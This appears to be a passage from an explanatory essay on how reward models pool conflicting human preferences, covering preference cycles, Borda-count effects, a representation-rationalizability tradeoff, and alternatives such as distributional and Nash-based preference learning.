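s(A) − s(B) = s(B) − s(C) = s(C) − s(A) = 0.69.

The three score differences always add up to zero, but here they would have to add up to 2.08. The best fit gives all three products the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. More data won't change this, and the scores are the same as they would be if nobody cared which product they got.

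Equal scores are a bad prediction here, but they could still be a good guide to action, depending on how strongly people prefer one product to another. If everyone values their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0, the three products have equal totals. The comparisons would be the same if the first group valued B at 0.9 and the other two groups valued their second choices at only 0.1, but B would then be clearly best, with a total of 1.9 against 1.1 for each of the others.

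No such cycle can arise when people differ only in a single θ and their rewards are linear in it. For any two batches, everyone who prefers the first then has a θ on the same side of a cut-off, as in the paperclip game. With an odd number of people and no ties, the larger side always includes the person with the middle θ, so the majority agrees with her on every pair, and her ranking has no cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar result by Duncan Black for options that lie along a line, such as tax rates, when everyone likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Adding a third product to the paperclips and staples makes a cycle possible.

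### What pooled comparisons measure

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a program that scores each answer to a prompt. They ask many people which of two answers is better, pool the replies, and fit one set of scores with the same formula.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied fitting one reward model to many people's choices when those choices depend on *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects the choices but isn't in the model's input, such as who is choosing. They proved that if all pairs of answers are compared equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, which is the share of people who prefer an answer to another, averaged over all the other answers.

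The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers ABC and 40% rank them BCA. A beats both rivals by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. B gets 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C in the data, it would rank A first. So the choice of answers to compare can decide which one wins.

A's supporters can also change the result by lying. If they claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators in general have an incentive to misreport their preferences, much like the people in a multi-principal game.

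The comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to each person. In one of their examples, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families and prefer answers that don't mention the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 point of convenience when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it is then worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it.

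### More features, more visible disagreement

A reward model first turns each answer into a list of features, and answers with the same features get the same score. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) ask what happens when the features become more detailed.

They measure a reward r by its *excess loss*, L(r) − L*, which is how much worse it predicts comparisons than someone who knew the true split on every pair. They show that this is exactly the sum of two parts. The *embedding loss* comes from features that fail to distinguish answers people see as different. The *agreement cost* comes from comparisons that no single set of scores can fit, even after merging the answers that look alike. Their main theorem gives a lower bound:

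L(r) − L* ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²P.

Here e is the average squared gap between the true splits and the splits after merging. P is the chance that three random answers form a cycle in which each beats the next with a share of at least ½ + δ, with less weight on cycles that contain a lopsided pair. ℓ is log((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)), so cycles with clearer majorities count for more. The theorem assumes the reward's predictions are not too extreme. As the features become more detailed, e can't rise and a lower bound on P can't fall.

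In the three-group cycle, if the features don't distinguish A from C, the best reward gives every product the same score, and its excess loss is about 0.038, all of it embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the best scores are still equal and the excess loss is still about 0.038, but all of it is agreement cost. The theorem's bound in the second case is about 0.012.

Dong and colleagues tested their result on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and comparisons of chatbot answers. As they added dimensions, embedding loss fell and agreement cost rose, and total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. They conclude that the richest features can be a worse choice than simpler ones.

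That conclusion needs qualifying, because the best possible excess loss can't rise if the richer features keep every distinction the simpler ones made, as the theorem's argument assumes. A reward model can ignore the new distinctions and fit at least as well as before. Any increase has to come from how a program fits the scores or which scores it allows. The result does establish that better features can't remove a cycle from people's preferences. It also extends to direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

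How often cycles occur in practice is less clear. Dong and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Liu and colleagues that a cycle becomes almost certain as the pool of annotators grows. This result can't hold for every population, because people who differ only in one number, θ, never produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, even small systematic departures from random rankings can make cycles much rarer.

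### Giving up the single score

One alternative keeps the single score but changes how the program fits it. According to Dong and colleagues, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show that reweighting the comparisons can make the scores match unanimous preferences, and also majority preferences when those form a consistent ranking. In the 60–40 example, A would then beat B. Reweighting doesn't help with a cycle, where no ranking agrees with every majority. Dong and colleagues also report a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that ordinary training already produces scores that match majority preferences if only one person labels each pair.

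Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, without telling the program which was which. The method detected the conflict, and penalising answers with uncertain scores made the reward model much less likely to favour *jailbroken* responses, in which a chatbot has been tricked into helping with something harmful. But the distribution doesn't show who disagrees, and a designer still has to decide how heavily to penalise disagreement.

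A system can also learn a separate reward for each person or group. The 2026 method of Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues does this with separate weights. Learning separate rewards avoids averaging away a minority's preferences, but the system needs enough data about each group and a way to tell which group a new user belongs to. It still has to combine the rewards when one action affects everybody.

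Munos and colleagues (2024), cited by Dong and colleagues, propose dropping scores and choosing answers through a game, a method they call *Nash learning from human feedback*. Two players each propose an answer, trying to offer the one that more people prefer. In the three-group cycle, the equilibrium is to choose A, B and C with equal probability, and no single answer beats this mixture on average. In the 60–40 example, the equilibrium is to always choose A.

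The game handles cycles without treating people as indifferent, but the chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. The game also doesn't account for how strongly people feel. The Pell Grant loses 80 to 20 in this game too, so the chatbot would never mention it.

### Something has to be chosen

A defender of a single reward can reply that these methods still aggregate people's preferences, because Robbie has to make some batch, and refusing to make any would also favour some people over others. The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (CEV is a proposal to base an AI's goals on what people would want if they knew more) argues more strongly that people who dislike adding up utilities should learn to accept it, because any alternative can lead an AI to choose something bad for everyone.

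The reply is right that a shared decision needs some rule, and Harsanyi's theorem is a good reason to take weighted sums seriously. But the theorem doesn't justify whatever weights a training process produces. The Borda count in a reward model is an aggregation rule that depends partly on which answers the developers chose to compare, and no one will be asked to justify it if it goes unnoticed.

Some decisions also don't have to be shared. A chatbot can mention the Pell Grant to the students who need it and leave it out for the rest. Sen showed that even letting people decide separately can conflict with unanimity when they care about each other's choices. In his example, Prude would rather nobody read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would sooner read it himself than let Lewd read it. Lewd wants to read it, but would prefer that Prude have to. If each decides only about his own reading, Lewd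 reads the book and Prude doesn't, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead. An assistant that serves each person separately would still have to decide whether to respect such wishes about other people.
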